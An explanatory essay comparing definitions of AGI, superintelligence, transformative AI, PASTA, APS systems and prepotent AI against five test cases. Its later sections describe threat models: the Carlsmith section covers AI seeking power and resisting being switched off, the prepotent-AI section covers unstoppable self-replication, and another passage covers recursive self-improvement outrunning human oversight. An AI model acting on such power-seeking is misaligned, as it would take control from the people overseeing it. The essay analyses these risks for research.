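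AI systems might continue to lag behind people in social understanding. Genewein and colleagues discuss N. Lawrence's argument that people can think far more than they can communicate, which forces them to form deep models of the world and of one another. Computers can exchange information so quickly that they may not need such models, and so may not develop them. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems some of this understanding anyway, but it isn't clear that it gives them enough.

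### Google DeepMind's higher bar

Genewein and colleagues, who include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They use artificial superintelligence, or "ASI", for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Universal AI is the theoretical limit above both. They identify it with AIXI, which scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Real systems could approximate this limit more and more closely.

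They require an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so in a tenth of the time or less. For a group of 20,000, that means doing at least 200,000 years of expert work in one year.

The imaginary experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because better tools make people more capable. If the experts could use any tool, they could match ASI at any task by building an ASI and asking it for the answer.

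Google DeepMind's definition of ASI sets a much higher bar than Bostrom's ordinary definition of superintelligence. A machine could be far better than anyone alive at physics and every other field, and still discover less in a year than 20,000 physicists would in ten. Bostrom would call it a superintelligence, but it wouldn't be ASI in Google DeepMind's sense. His book also describes a "strong superintelligence", vastly more intelligent than the whole of contemporary humanity combined, which is a higher bar still. Two people could therefore agree on everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is a superintelligence.

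Google DeepMind's bar is hard to test against in practice, as the report acknowledges. Nobody is going to hire tens of thousands of experts for a decade to provide a comparison for each test question, and everyday tasks wouldn't distinguish ASI from a lesser system. The report mentions that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, suggested giving an AI the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. That would be a remarkable achievement, but it is a much lower bar, because a single person has already done it.

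The one-scale objection also applies to the report, since it places AGI, ASI and Universal AI on a continuum of scores. In its defence, the report says it doesn't use the measure literally, and it acknowledges that two systems with similar scores could have very different strengths. Used this way, the measure seems adequate for a rough ordering, but not for saying exactly where ASI begins.

Good imagined an explosion that would leave people far behind. Genewein and colleagues think human-level AI might instead start a series of transformations, as AI leads to breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another. They base this partly on trends in computing. They estimate that each year hardware improves by a factor of 1.5, spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5 and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year,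 which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. They don't claim that the trend will last, or that AI's abilities would rise in proportion, but they see no good reason to expect progress to stop at the human level.

### The verdict on the five cases

None of the five cases is a superintelligence as described, but they fall short for different reasons.

| Case | Good and Bostrom | Google DeepMind's ASI |
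|---|---|---|
| Surveillance system | No, it has one skill | No, for the same reason |
| Remote worker | No, it only matches the median employee | No, but it is close to the report's AGI |
| Costly scientist | No, it equals the best researchers and works only in science | No, and it is also too slow |
| Researcher without goals | Not at the level of a human team, but its lack of goals is no obstacle | No, a research team is far smaller than the groups it would have to beat |
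| Best public models of late 2026 | No, they are superhuman in some domains and weak in others | No, for the same reason |

The remote worker could come closer to superintelligence if its owner ran many copies at high speed. A million copies at normal speed would be like a million average employees, and it is unclear whether together they could do what the best specialists do.

The costly scientist's billion-dollar price is irrelevant to all three definitions, and it might also be temporary. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work fell by a factor of four each year, a job that costs a billion dollars now would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. The machine would be no cleverer, but a government that could once afford to ask it twenty questions could then ask millions, if there were enough computers to answer them.

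The researcher without goals could become a superintelligence if its abilities improved enough, since neither Good's definition nor Bostrom's requires a machine to have goals. Good's intelligence explosion could also begin with such a system if somebody kept asking it to design a better one. Genewein and colleagues accept that a superintelligent question-answerer without goals is possible in theory, but they expect economic pressure to push developers towards more autonomous systems, because human supervision is slow and expensive.

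The public models of late 2026 fall short of superintelligence because their abilities are uneven. AI has found a proof about the equations of fluid flow and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Few people could do either. But Good required superiority in all intellectual activities, and Bostrom in virtually all. These models still do worse than competent professionals at some ordinary office work.

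## Transformative AI: defining a system by its effect on history

Transformative AI is defined by how much it changes the world, whereas human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence are defined by comparing machines with people. A brilliant system that nobody used might therefore not qualify as transformative. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in May 2016 for Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which was planning how much effort to put into the risks of AI. Forecasters and economists later adopted it, and several changed its meaning.

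### Karnofsky's two definitions

Nine months earlier, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky co-founded, had used the survey term "high-level machine intelligence". But GiveWell also thought that a narrower system, which only analysed scientific papers and proposed experiments, might transform the world first and change the nature of the risks. GiveWell had no name for this kind of AI.

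To define transformative AI, Karnofsky asked what the most significant developments in history were and whether AI could match them. When Open Philanthropy looked for long shots in American policy, it considered changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and he wanted something larger. He settled on the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which he thought had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. Both happened in the last 10,000 years or so, and one of them within the last 300, so he didn't think anyone could dismiss a third such change as unprecedented.

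His short definition is AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution." Because this leaves a lot to judgment, he added a detailed definition. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- Science: the AI could do everything that human scientists would have to do, without their help, to develop a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
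- Jobs: the AI could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- AI-centred technology: surveillance, autonomous weapons or something else built around AI becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Only the jobs description is purely about ability. The other two still depend on what happens to the world.

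Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the short one, but he noted that neither strictly implies the other. A system that could do most jobs would fit the jobs description even if every government banned it and it transformed nothing. Conversely, AI that made human scientists ten times as productive, but could never work without them, might set off a revolution and still fit none of the three descriptions.

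### Why he wanted a less restrictive term

Karnofsky expected that any superintelligence, AGI or high-level machine intelligence would probably fit the jobs description and so be transformative. But a transformative AI need not be any of these, because it might bring about a revolution by outperforming people in only a few domains. It might, for instance, greatly accelerate one important area of science and be of little use elsewhere.

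Karnofsky had two reasons for including such systems. One was that their risks might differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention. A companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished misuse from accidents. In misuse, AI speeds up the development of some powerful technology and a dictator or terrorist gets hold of it. In an accident, a capable and autonomous system pursues a goal that its designers specified badly. Karnofsky thought an accident could plausibly cause a global catastrophe only with certain kinds of transformative AI. Misuse does not require an autonomous system, since a research tool with no goals of its own could still help someone design a weapon.

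His other reason was that there are many paths to transformative AI, and not all of them involve copying most of what the human brain does. This makes a forecast easier to defend, because a sceptic who thinks each path is unlikely would still have to accept a higher chance that at least one succeeds. If three independent paths each have a 4 percent chance of success within 20 years, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.96^3$, or about 11.5 percent. Someone forecasting superintelligence could count only the paths that lead to it.

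### The forecast and the case for funding

Karnofsky estimated at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 percent. For comparison, he estimated at most a 5 percent chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat in the same period.

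Most of Karnofsky's evidence concerned AI with broad abilities rather than the narrower paths. He drew on a survey about high-level machine intelligence, but he put more weight on long conversations with three friends who were junior AI researchers, including Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. With others, they had listed the main unsolved problems in AI. Their rough estimates pointed to a 10 percent chance or more, and Karnofsky could easily imagine progress on a few of those problems bringing AI up to human performance in many domains. Because transformative AI also includes kinds that are easier to build, a forecast for a more demanding kind should, if anything, be too low for the whole category. He admitted that he couldn't expect outsiders to find private conversations very convincing.

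The figure mattered because Open Philanthropy judged causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. On importance, Karnofsky argued that the stakes were higher than those of any American policy issue, even after discounting them for a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years". On tractability, he had once believed that current safety research would be useless by the time transformative AI arrived, because the technology would look so different. That argument was weaker if the technology might arrive within 20 years. He considered 20 years urgent for a philanthropist, because past philanthropy had often taken a very long time to produce results. Without the forecast, AI would still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

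Karnofsky's broad definition made his forecast easier to defend but less informative about any particular danger. His 10 percent covers every path to transformative AI, including those where a catastrophic accident makes no sense. If those paths accounted for half of it, the chance of systems that might cause such an accident would be only 5 percent. This doesn't undermine his argument, since he also cared about misuse, but his figure is not the chance of AI that could escape human control.

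Five years later, in the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), the Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra said the biggest question for the organisation's decisions was whether there was a plausible case, with a probability in the tens of percent, for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. If there was, grantmakers could guess which institutions would build it, and perhaps even which designs they would use, and could fund specific work. If it was 40 to 80 years away, they would do better to support slower projects, such as work with high school students, and the people to reach would be the parents of future AI researchers.

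### How other writers changed the threshold

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared Karnofsky's wording with three later definitions and found all four ambiguous. In 2018, the political scientist Allan Dafoe defined transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". In 2019, Baobao Zhang and Dafoe defined it as systems whose long-term effects "may be as profound as the industrial revolution". Both definitions require only that the AI *could* have the effect, so a system might qualify before it has changed anything.

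Horowitz's 2018 definition differs from the others. It defines transformative AI by ability, as AI that goes beyond a narrow task but "falls short of achieving superintelligence." This excludes superintelligence, which Karnofsky had deliberately included, so a system could stop being transformative by becoming too capable.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to sort out the confusion by asking what transformative technologies have had in common. Their answer was practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Nobody could abolish electricity now without enormous loss of life, for example. They then separated changes by how many parts of life they affect and by how extreme they are, which gave them three levels:

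| Level | What the AI could do | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Irreversibly change most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Also radically change measures of human progress, or reverse trends that seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

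The levels are useful, particularly for a technology like nuclear weapons, which changed war completely but never spread through the economy. The labels are less useful because they conflict with Karnofsky's. His "transformative AI" corresponds to *radically* transformative AI in this scheme, where plain "transformative AI" means something on the scale of electricity. Two people can therefore use the same term, both cite a published definition, and mean systems a whole level apart.

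Karnofsky's wording became looser too. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, he described AI powerful enough to bring about a "new, qualitatively different future", and focused on PASTA, his term for AI that could automate scientific and technological progress. By October 2024 Open Philanthropy staff were describing transformative AI as systems that "could match or surpass human intelligence" and dramatically alter civilisation, which reintroduced the comparison with people that the term had been coined to avoid.

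### Definitions by economic growth

Cotra needed a definition she could put into a forecasting model, so she defined transformative AI by economic growth. The world economy doubles about every 25 years, and transformative AI would make it grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, gives the threshold as growth of about 20 to 30 percent a year and uses the top of that range to define "explosive growth".

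If an economy grows at a yearly rate $g$, the number of years it takes to double is

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

| | Growth of 3 percent | Growth of 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to double | About 23 years | About 2.6 years |
| Size after 10 years, starting from 1 | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Size after 25 years, starting from 1 | 2.1 | 706 |

An economy growing 3 percent a year would take about 89 years to grow as much as one growing 30 percent a year does in ten. Davidson's shorter account for general readers, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), illustrates this by imagining familiar changes happening ten times faster. Electrification in Britain and America, which took from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. Mobile phones would have gone from a $10,000 device with 30 minutes of talk time to smartphones with 3.5 billion users in about four years.

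Davidson thought such growth was plausible because of a feedback loop that some economists believe drove growth in the past. New ideas, such as better farming methods, allowed more people to live, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier, which broke the loop, and the growth rate has been roughly steady since 1900. AI that could do research might restart the loop, since its ideas would lead to more and better AI systems, which would produce more ideas. AI would have to replace people in most jobs for this to happen, including running factories and starting businesses. If some essential tasks still needed people, those tasks could limit growth.

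Small differences in wording matter even when a definition uses a number instead of a comparison with the industrial revolution. *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (2025) includes a scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years. Growth rises roughly tenfold, to 18 percent a year, and wages fall by about 85 percent. Despite full automation, this scenario would satisfy Cotra's "ten times faster" but narrowly miss the 20 to 30 percent range.

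Defining transformative AI as AI that causes explosive growth also makes it pointless to ask whether transformative AI would cause explosive growth, a question economists would like to investigate. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, avoid this problem by starting with systems that can automate essentially all work and then working out what happens to growth. They conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) stays closer to Karnofsky's definition but adds that the transition must take much less time than the earlier revolutions did.

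### Objections to defining AI by its effects

The most obvious objection is that nobody can confirm an effect until it has happened. The industrial revolution in Britain took about a century, and an observer in its second decade could hardly have known how it would turn out. Karnofsky's forecast for 2036 may be impossible to check even in 2036. Muehlhauser wrote in a footnote that Open Philanthropy didn't necessarily expect the full impact by then, only a decent chance that it would be more or less "locked" in.

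Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone respond by classifying systems by their *potential* to cause change, since nobody can be certain of the effect in advance. People can then use the term in time to act, but they have to agree on what a new system could lead to, which is usually what they disagree about. The jobs description is a better answer because researchers can test a machine on tasks before any employer adopts it.

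Cotra conceded to Filan that the definition isn't concrete, but she thought the tradeoff was worthwhile because it avoided questions such as "what if it can't love?" and whether the AI would be one program or many. When she needed a date, her proxy was the year in which someone could afford to train a single model that would transform the economy if people ran copies of it everywhere. To estimate what such a model would need, she started from a virtual human who could work remotely. She was therefore forecasting an ability and assuming that it would transform the economy.

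A delay in noticing the effect could also be dangerous. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that AI might take over before economic growth accelerates. Anyone watching the growth figures would then get no warning. This is a strong objection to using growth as a measure, but a weaker one to Karnofsky's short definition, since an AI takeover would surely be a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution.

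A system's effects also depend on how society adopts it. Cotra dealt with this by assuming that the software is "used everywhere that it would be economically profitable", as quoted by Kokotajlo. Under this assumption, slow managers and cautious customers don't affect whether a system counts as transformative, but the law still can, because it affects what is profitable.

This assumption is easy to overlook, and Davidson's summary of Cotra's definition omits it. He writes that if growth were going to stay near 3 percent until 2100, this would rule out transformative AI. That follows only without the assumption, because under Cotra's full definition the software could exist for decades even if the world refused to use it.

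The last objection is that others use the word "transformative" more loosely. By 2018 Deloitte, the Brookings Institution and the White House were all saying that AI was already transforming business or society. Much of this talk concerned a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that sounds like Karnofsky's definition but usually means something far smaller. Muehlhauser partly blamed the phrase for the misunderstandings that led Open Philanthropy to publish its clarification. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history and found that the change after the original industrial revolution was much larger than any caused by the Black Death, the world wars or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

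The charts make the intended scale clear, but they don't quite fit Karnofsky's post. One of his examples of transformative AI was a speed-up of science like that of the Scientific Revolution, and Muehlhauser lists the Scientific Revolution among the smaller events. Perhaps it mattered mainly through what came later. Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* defends the term as a milestone for planning because it focuses on AI's impact on society and is "well-defined" in the literature. The focus on impact is an advantage, but "well-defined" is too generous for a term whose published thresholds range from the impact of electricity to that of the industrial revolution.

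### The verdict on the five cases

| Case | Karnofsky's definitions | The three levels | Growth of 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance system | Depends on how far it spreads | Narrowly transformative, perhaps more | No |
| Remote worker | Borderline on the jobs description | Transformative, perhaps radically | Yes for Cotra, doubtful for Davidson |
| Costly scientist | Almost certainly not | Probably none | No |
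| Researcher without goals | Very likely | Probably radically transformative | Possible |
| Best public models of late 2026 | Not yet, as far as anyone can tell | Probably transformative | No |

The surveillance system fails every definition based on broad ability, so Karnofsky's term should be most useful for this case. His detailed definition mentions surveillance, but it also requires the system to be the main driver of a transition comparable to the industrial revolution. If the system let one government rule unopposed for generations, that would be a catastrophe for its people, but it probably wouldn't count, because history contains many long tyrannies. The same program probably would count if most of the world's governments bought it and none of them could ever fall, because that would permanently change how human beings live.

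Karnofsky accepted this. He wrote that whether a leap in surveillance was transformative would depend on how it played out, and that such a leap could matter even if it wasn't transformative.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone classify AI surveillance as narrowly transformative, and the test case fits their idea of irreversible change well, because the program catches anyone who begins to organise against the government. They acknowledge the counter-argument that lasting authoritarian rule would affect far more than policing. If it ended political freedom around the world, it might count as radically transformative, because it would reverse a trend that people had thought irreversible. They also say that whether surveillance ends dissent depends more on politics than on technology, so engineers could not determine how transformative the program is by examining it. Growth-based definitions would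 not count the program as transformative if the economy kept growing at 3 percent a year, which it could do under a government that nobody could remove.

The remote worker closely resembles Cotra's virtual human, which she thought would be enough to transform the economy. Davidson's conditions are harder for it to meet because it can't do the physical work in a factory. Whether it meets the jobs description depends on wages. Most of the world's jobs probably involve some physical work, but one estimate in *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* assumes that cognitive work makes up about 60 percent of the economy by wages. The system would meet the description if people could do enough of that work from home.

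The costly scientist has remarkable abilities but very little effect, because its twenty answers amount to twenty years of work by one excellent researcher, and the world already has many such researchers. If one of the answers started a revolution, the science description would apply in retrospect, since it includes no limit on cost. A large fall in price would make the machine transformative even if its intelligence stayed the same.

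The researcher without goals fits the science description almost exactly, since that description doesn't depend on whether a system has goals. Whether it would also produce 30 percent growth depends on how quickly people could build what it invented.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone named larger language models as a plausible route to their middle level, that of electricity, and the models of late 2026 are descendants of those systems. Today's models can't do most of the world's jobs, and the world economy isn't growing ten times faster. Historians may be able to say in several decades whether these models have already begun a transition on Karnofsky's scale.

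## PASTA, APS systems and prepotent AI

"Transformative AI" covers so many possible systems that the term can't be used to explain how any one of them would do harm. In 2020 and 2021, writers worried about AI introduced narrower terms, each built around one argument. PASTA was introduced to argue that automating research would be enough to change the world very quickly. "APS system" is used in the argument that AI might seek power over people, and "prepotent AI" in the argument that people could lose control of the planet to a technology that need not have general intelligence or aims. In 2025 the physicist Anthony Aguirre defined "AGI" itself in a similar way.

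### PASTA and the bottleneck in research

PASTA stands for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defined it as AI that can "essentially automate all of the human activities needed to speed up" science and technology.

His argument starts from the shortage of minds to do research. Computers already help, but people still have to do some of the steps, and the number of people grows slowly. If AI could do every step, its owners could add researchers by copying it, and could run the copies faster. Some of the copies' ideas would be better or cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, which is the feedback loop in Davidson's account of explosive growth.

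The word "all" matters a great deal here. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work in a project instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. The project still takes a tenth as long as before, so research can speed up at most tenfold. In general, if AI takes over a fraction $f$ of the work, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

If AI automates 99 percent of research, the remaining human work limits the speedup to a hundredfold. At 100 percent, people no longer limit it, although experiments still take time. Good's intelligence explosion required a machine far better than any person at designing machines, but Karnofsky needed only machines as good as people at making more such machines, because running many copies would make up for the lack of superhuman ability.

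Karnofsky deliberately left general intelligence out of his definition of PASTA, because he wanted to drop the "unnecessary baggage" of the debate over AGI and thought something narrower would be enough. He also didn't require PASTA to be a single system. He expected companies to develop many kinds of AI for their own commercial reasons: some to write papers, some to design manufacturing processes, some to check other systems' work and some to manage the rest. At some point, a set of these systems might together be able to do all the research work that had once required a person.

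A PASTA system also doesn't need goals of its own, though Karnofsky thought it might acquire some. Developers train these systems by trial and error and understand little of what goes on inside them. If they rewarded a system whenever it advanced technology, and these advances usually gave it control of more electric power, it might end up pursuing electric power for its own sake. Its developers might not notice this until the system was very capable. People could also use an obedient PASTA system to invent devastating weapons, so the term covers both dangers.

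The definition of PASTA doesn't specify how much faster progress has to become. AI that replaced every scientist and made progress 10 percent faster would meet it, though that speed-up wouldn't be explosive. Karnofsky's case for explosive progress depends on his argument about copying and feedback, which a reader can doubt while accepting the definition.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

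AI companies now use a concept similar to PASTA but limited to AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement as the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic expected this at an unknown date in the future. It also reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025, though the amount of code is a poor measure of how fast the models improve.

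*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains a more careful measure in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic can meet the policy's threshold in either of two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is roughly PASTA confined to a single company. The second is for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, so that one year brings two years' progress. This counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't necessarily enough, since progress also depends on things like computing power.

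The route based on speed matters because AI could greatly accelerate research long before it replaced all human researchers. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility when arguing that the risk was low.

In August, Anthropic reported that the acceleration was still less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

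METR then studied the company's progress up to October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Readers can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

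On 10 November, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its forecasts for future models and its general pace of progress, not on the performance of its existing models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the announcement was about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

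The policy allows this because Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling for the threshold to apply. Like transformative AI, an acceleration is hard to confirm in time to act, because by the time it shows up in test results, researchers have already done the work that caused it. A company that counts expected acceleration can act earlier, but outsiders then have to trust its forecasts. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when.

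Zinner says the company's plans for this stage include recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for concerning behaviour by staff and AI systems. Writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026) said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Meeting the threshold is therefore a reason to watch the research more closely, but it does not mean that AI now runs the research.

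### APS systems and the argument about power

PASTA could be dangerous with or without goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wanted to examine one danger in detail, which is that AI systems might take power from people because the systems' objectives are wrong. He defined an APS system by three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that "grant significant power in today's world" when done at an advanced level. Examples are scientific research, hacking, military strategy and persuasion.
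- Agentic planning: it has objectives, uses models of the world to plan how to achieve them, and carries out the plans.
- Strategic awareness: those models are accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

A thermostat doesn't plan. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't by itself make a language model a planner, since it might not be using the plan to pursue anything. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use the answers in its plans.

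Carlsmith chose these properties because a system that has them may have a reason to seek power even if nobody gave it power as a goal. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any objective, and a system that plans and understands this may try to get them. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, while a capable power-seeking system would work against people who wanted to stop it.

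He left out human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence because he thought the danger didn't require any of them. APS systems also don't have to improve themselves, have permanent goals or maximise any mathematical function. He rejected "transformative AI" because AI that disempowered everyone would certainly be transformative, and he couldn't define the cause by the outcome he was trying to forecast. He set the capability requirement low on purpose, so some APS systems might pose little threat. He doubted that any capability threshold could be both necessary and sufficient for danger.

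Carlsmith then gave a six-premise argument for catastrophe by 2070, with a rough probability for each premise assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
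| Some of those in use seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

He has doubts about several of the premises. The second might fail because collections of specialised systems could do the useful work without planning or awareness. The third might fail because ordinary testing reveals most of the problems. The fifth is a big step, since a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, and governments might respond to a disaster on that scale before anything worse happened.

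Carlsmith didn't want anyone to rely heavily on the result. Using low and high values for the premises, he got answers from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. He also recognised that long chains of premises can push an estimate down, because people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain. As a check, he shortened the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. He admitted that this is weak confirmation, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. Power-seeking AI could also cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, so he would have added a percentage point or two. The estimate doesn't cover people misusing AI that does what they want.

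In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, but he didn't publish new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed. Raising both of the 40 percent figures to 57 percent would take the total above 10 percent, while becoming certain of the first premise alone would raise it only to 7.9 percent.

### Prepotent AI needs neither general intelligence nor agency

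Carlsmith's argument depends on a system having something like objectives. Critch and Krueger wanted a term that would still apply if the dangerous technology had none. They call an AI system prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

- The transformation is at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
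- No group of people existing at the time could stop or reverse it, even if every one of them agreed to try. Merely changing the form it takes doesn't count as stopping it.

Critch and Krueger treat prepotent AI as the part of transformative AI that people can't stop. But their wording is stricter than Karnofsky's, because it requires a change comparable to all of human history rather than to one of the great revolutions.

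Critch and Krueger illustrate prepotent AI with a virus. A virus can kill an animal by taking apart the animal's cells to make copies of itself. It isn't more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense, and it only has to get past the immune system. AI that copied itself and consumed the Earth's resources too fast for people to intervene would be prepotent in the same way. Critch and Krueger also describe two other routes that are more familiar. AI could outperform all the world's top scientists and engineers together, or it could persuade nations to hand over their resources. Each route needs a different ability, so a definition based on overall intelligence could miss some of them.

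For a similar reason, an AI system doesn't have to be an agent to be prepotent. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or anyone would call the whole an agent. They avoided starting from superintelligence partly because Bostrom's arguments that it would be unstoppable seemed to assume it would act like a rational agent.

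A prepotent system wouldn't necessarily cause human extinction. Critch and Krueger call it misaligned only if it would create conditions in which the human species can't survive, so a system that kept all of humanity alive in captivity wouldn't be misaligned in their sense. The word normally has a much broader meaning and describes AI that fails to do what people want.

Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI would probably be fatal to people if nobody took care to make it safe. People need a particular range of temperatures, breathable air, liquid water and complex food, while machines already work under the ocean and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth, if they continued for long enough, would make it uninhabitable for people, as most planets are. They call this the Human Fragility Argument.

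The comparison with random planets is the weakest part of the argument, because engineers don't choose their designs at random and most of them want to survive. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety, and they don't claim to know how much would be enough. The argument therefore supports the claim that safety wouldn't come automatically more strongly than it supports any estimate of how likely extinction is.

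### Aguirre's three overlapping properties

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) redefines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which share its initials. Autonomy means acting without supervision, generality means breadth and adaptability, and intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. Full AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts. No single person is that good at everything, so full AGI is closer to a large team of leading specialists than to "human-level AI".

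He argues that software with only one or two of the properties still leaves work for people, whereas software with all three could replace them entirely. He also thinks people couldn't control such a system if it were more capable than they are. He would therefore make developers strictly liable for harm from AI that combines the three, and encourage what he calls Tool AI, which can be very capable but doesn't combine all three and stays under human control.

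This gives engineers a choice that is less clear in the definitions by Carlsmith and by Critch and Krueger. A medical research system could be highly intelligent if it were narrow, or general if it waited for instructions. But Aguirre's definition fits the virus example poorly, because fast replication requires autonomy but not much generality. Critch and Krueger would therefore also worry about some systems that his rules wouldn't treat most strictly.

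### The five cases under the narrower terms

| Case | PASTA | APS system | Prepotent AI | Aguirre's full AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance system | No | No, it doesn't plan | No, people could stop it together | No, it is narrow |
| Remote worker | Not quite, it can't run a laboratory | No, it only matches the median | No | No, it is well below top experts |
| Costly scientist | No, it would hardly speed anything up | Not as described, it only equals the best | No | No, it works only in science |
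| Researcher without goals | Yes | Possibly | Not by itself | No, it has little autonomy |
| Best public models of late 2026 | No | Arguably | No | No, their abilities are too uneven |

The surveillance system isn't "unstoppable" in Critch and Krueger's sense, because people could stop it if they all agreed to. It relies on police officers to make the arrests, so it would be useless if everyone in the country stopped cooperating. A tyranny survives by preventing such agreement, but the definition assumes that people can agree. It therefore excludes the surveillance system, whether or not the system's effects match those of all human history.

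The terms differ most on the researcher without goals. It automates research, including AI research, so it is almost exactly what Karnofsky meant by PASTA. Aguirre would place it much nearer to Tool AI, because it does nothing until someone asks. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner even if it plans only after receiving a task, and a system that can only answer questions may also qualify. The researcher plans its experiments, so whether it is an APS system would depend on whether it outperforms the best scientists and takes account of power when it plans.

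If it does qualify, it is an APS system that doesn't seek power. Carlsmith's definition allows this because it only picks out systems for which power-seeking is worth considering. His later premises deal with whether those systems would seek power.

The costly machine scientist isn't PASTA because its twenty answers would barely change the pace of science. Its cost wouldn't stop it from being an APS system, because Carlsmith put cost in his first premise rather than in his definition. It would be an APS system, though an unaffordable one, if it became slightly better than the best scientists and planned with an understanding of power.

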